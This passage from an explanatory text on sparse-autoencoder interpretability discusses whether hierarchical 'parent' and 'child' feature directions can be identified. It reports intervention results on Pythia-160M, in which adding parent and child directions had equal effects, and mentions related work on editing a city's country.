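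Comparing subspaces could show that a family of concepts is reproducible even when its atoms are not. But it can't identify the parent, because the correct tree with $p$ above $r$, the absorbed dictionary, and the reversed tree with $p+r$ above $-r$ all span the same plane.

### Interventions on a parent

An intervention can test whether the language model uses the hierarchy. If it does, removing the "dog" component from its representations should change how it handles both corgis and poodles, while removing only the component that distinguishes corgis from other dogs should not change how it handles poodles.

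The effect of removing a parent has to appear in later layers or in the model's output, because checking the SAE's own codes isn't enough. In a gated SAE, switching off a parent switches off its children by design. In an ungated SAE, subtracting $p$ from a corgi token leaves $r$, and the correct child encoder returns the same coefficient as before.

Zhang and colleagues changed the activations at layer 6 of Pythia-160M and measured how strongly the model then favored the parent category's word. These are the median changes in that preference:

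| Intervention | Median change |
|---|---|
| Add the parent direction | +0.0523 |
| Add a child direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the reversed parent direction | −0.0474 |
| Add a random direction | −0.0003 |
| Remove the parent direction | −0.0086 |

The sign reversal and the near-zero effect of random directions show that the family's directions affect the model's behavior. But the parent and child directions had the same effect, so the experiment doesn't identify which one is the parent. In the study's theory, each child direction contains the parent direction, so adding a child would also add some of the parent. Zhang and colleagues propose making the two directions orthogonal before intervening. They measured only the parent category, so they didn't test the effect of a parent on its children.

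Sakata and colleagues came closer to testing links when they edited a city's country and found that its continent often changed as well. However, they used directions from linear maps fitted to known hierarchies, not atoms found by an SAE.
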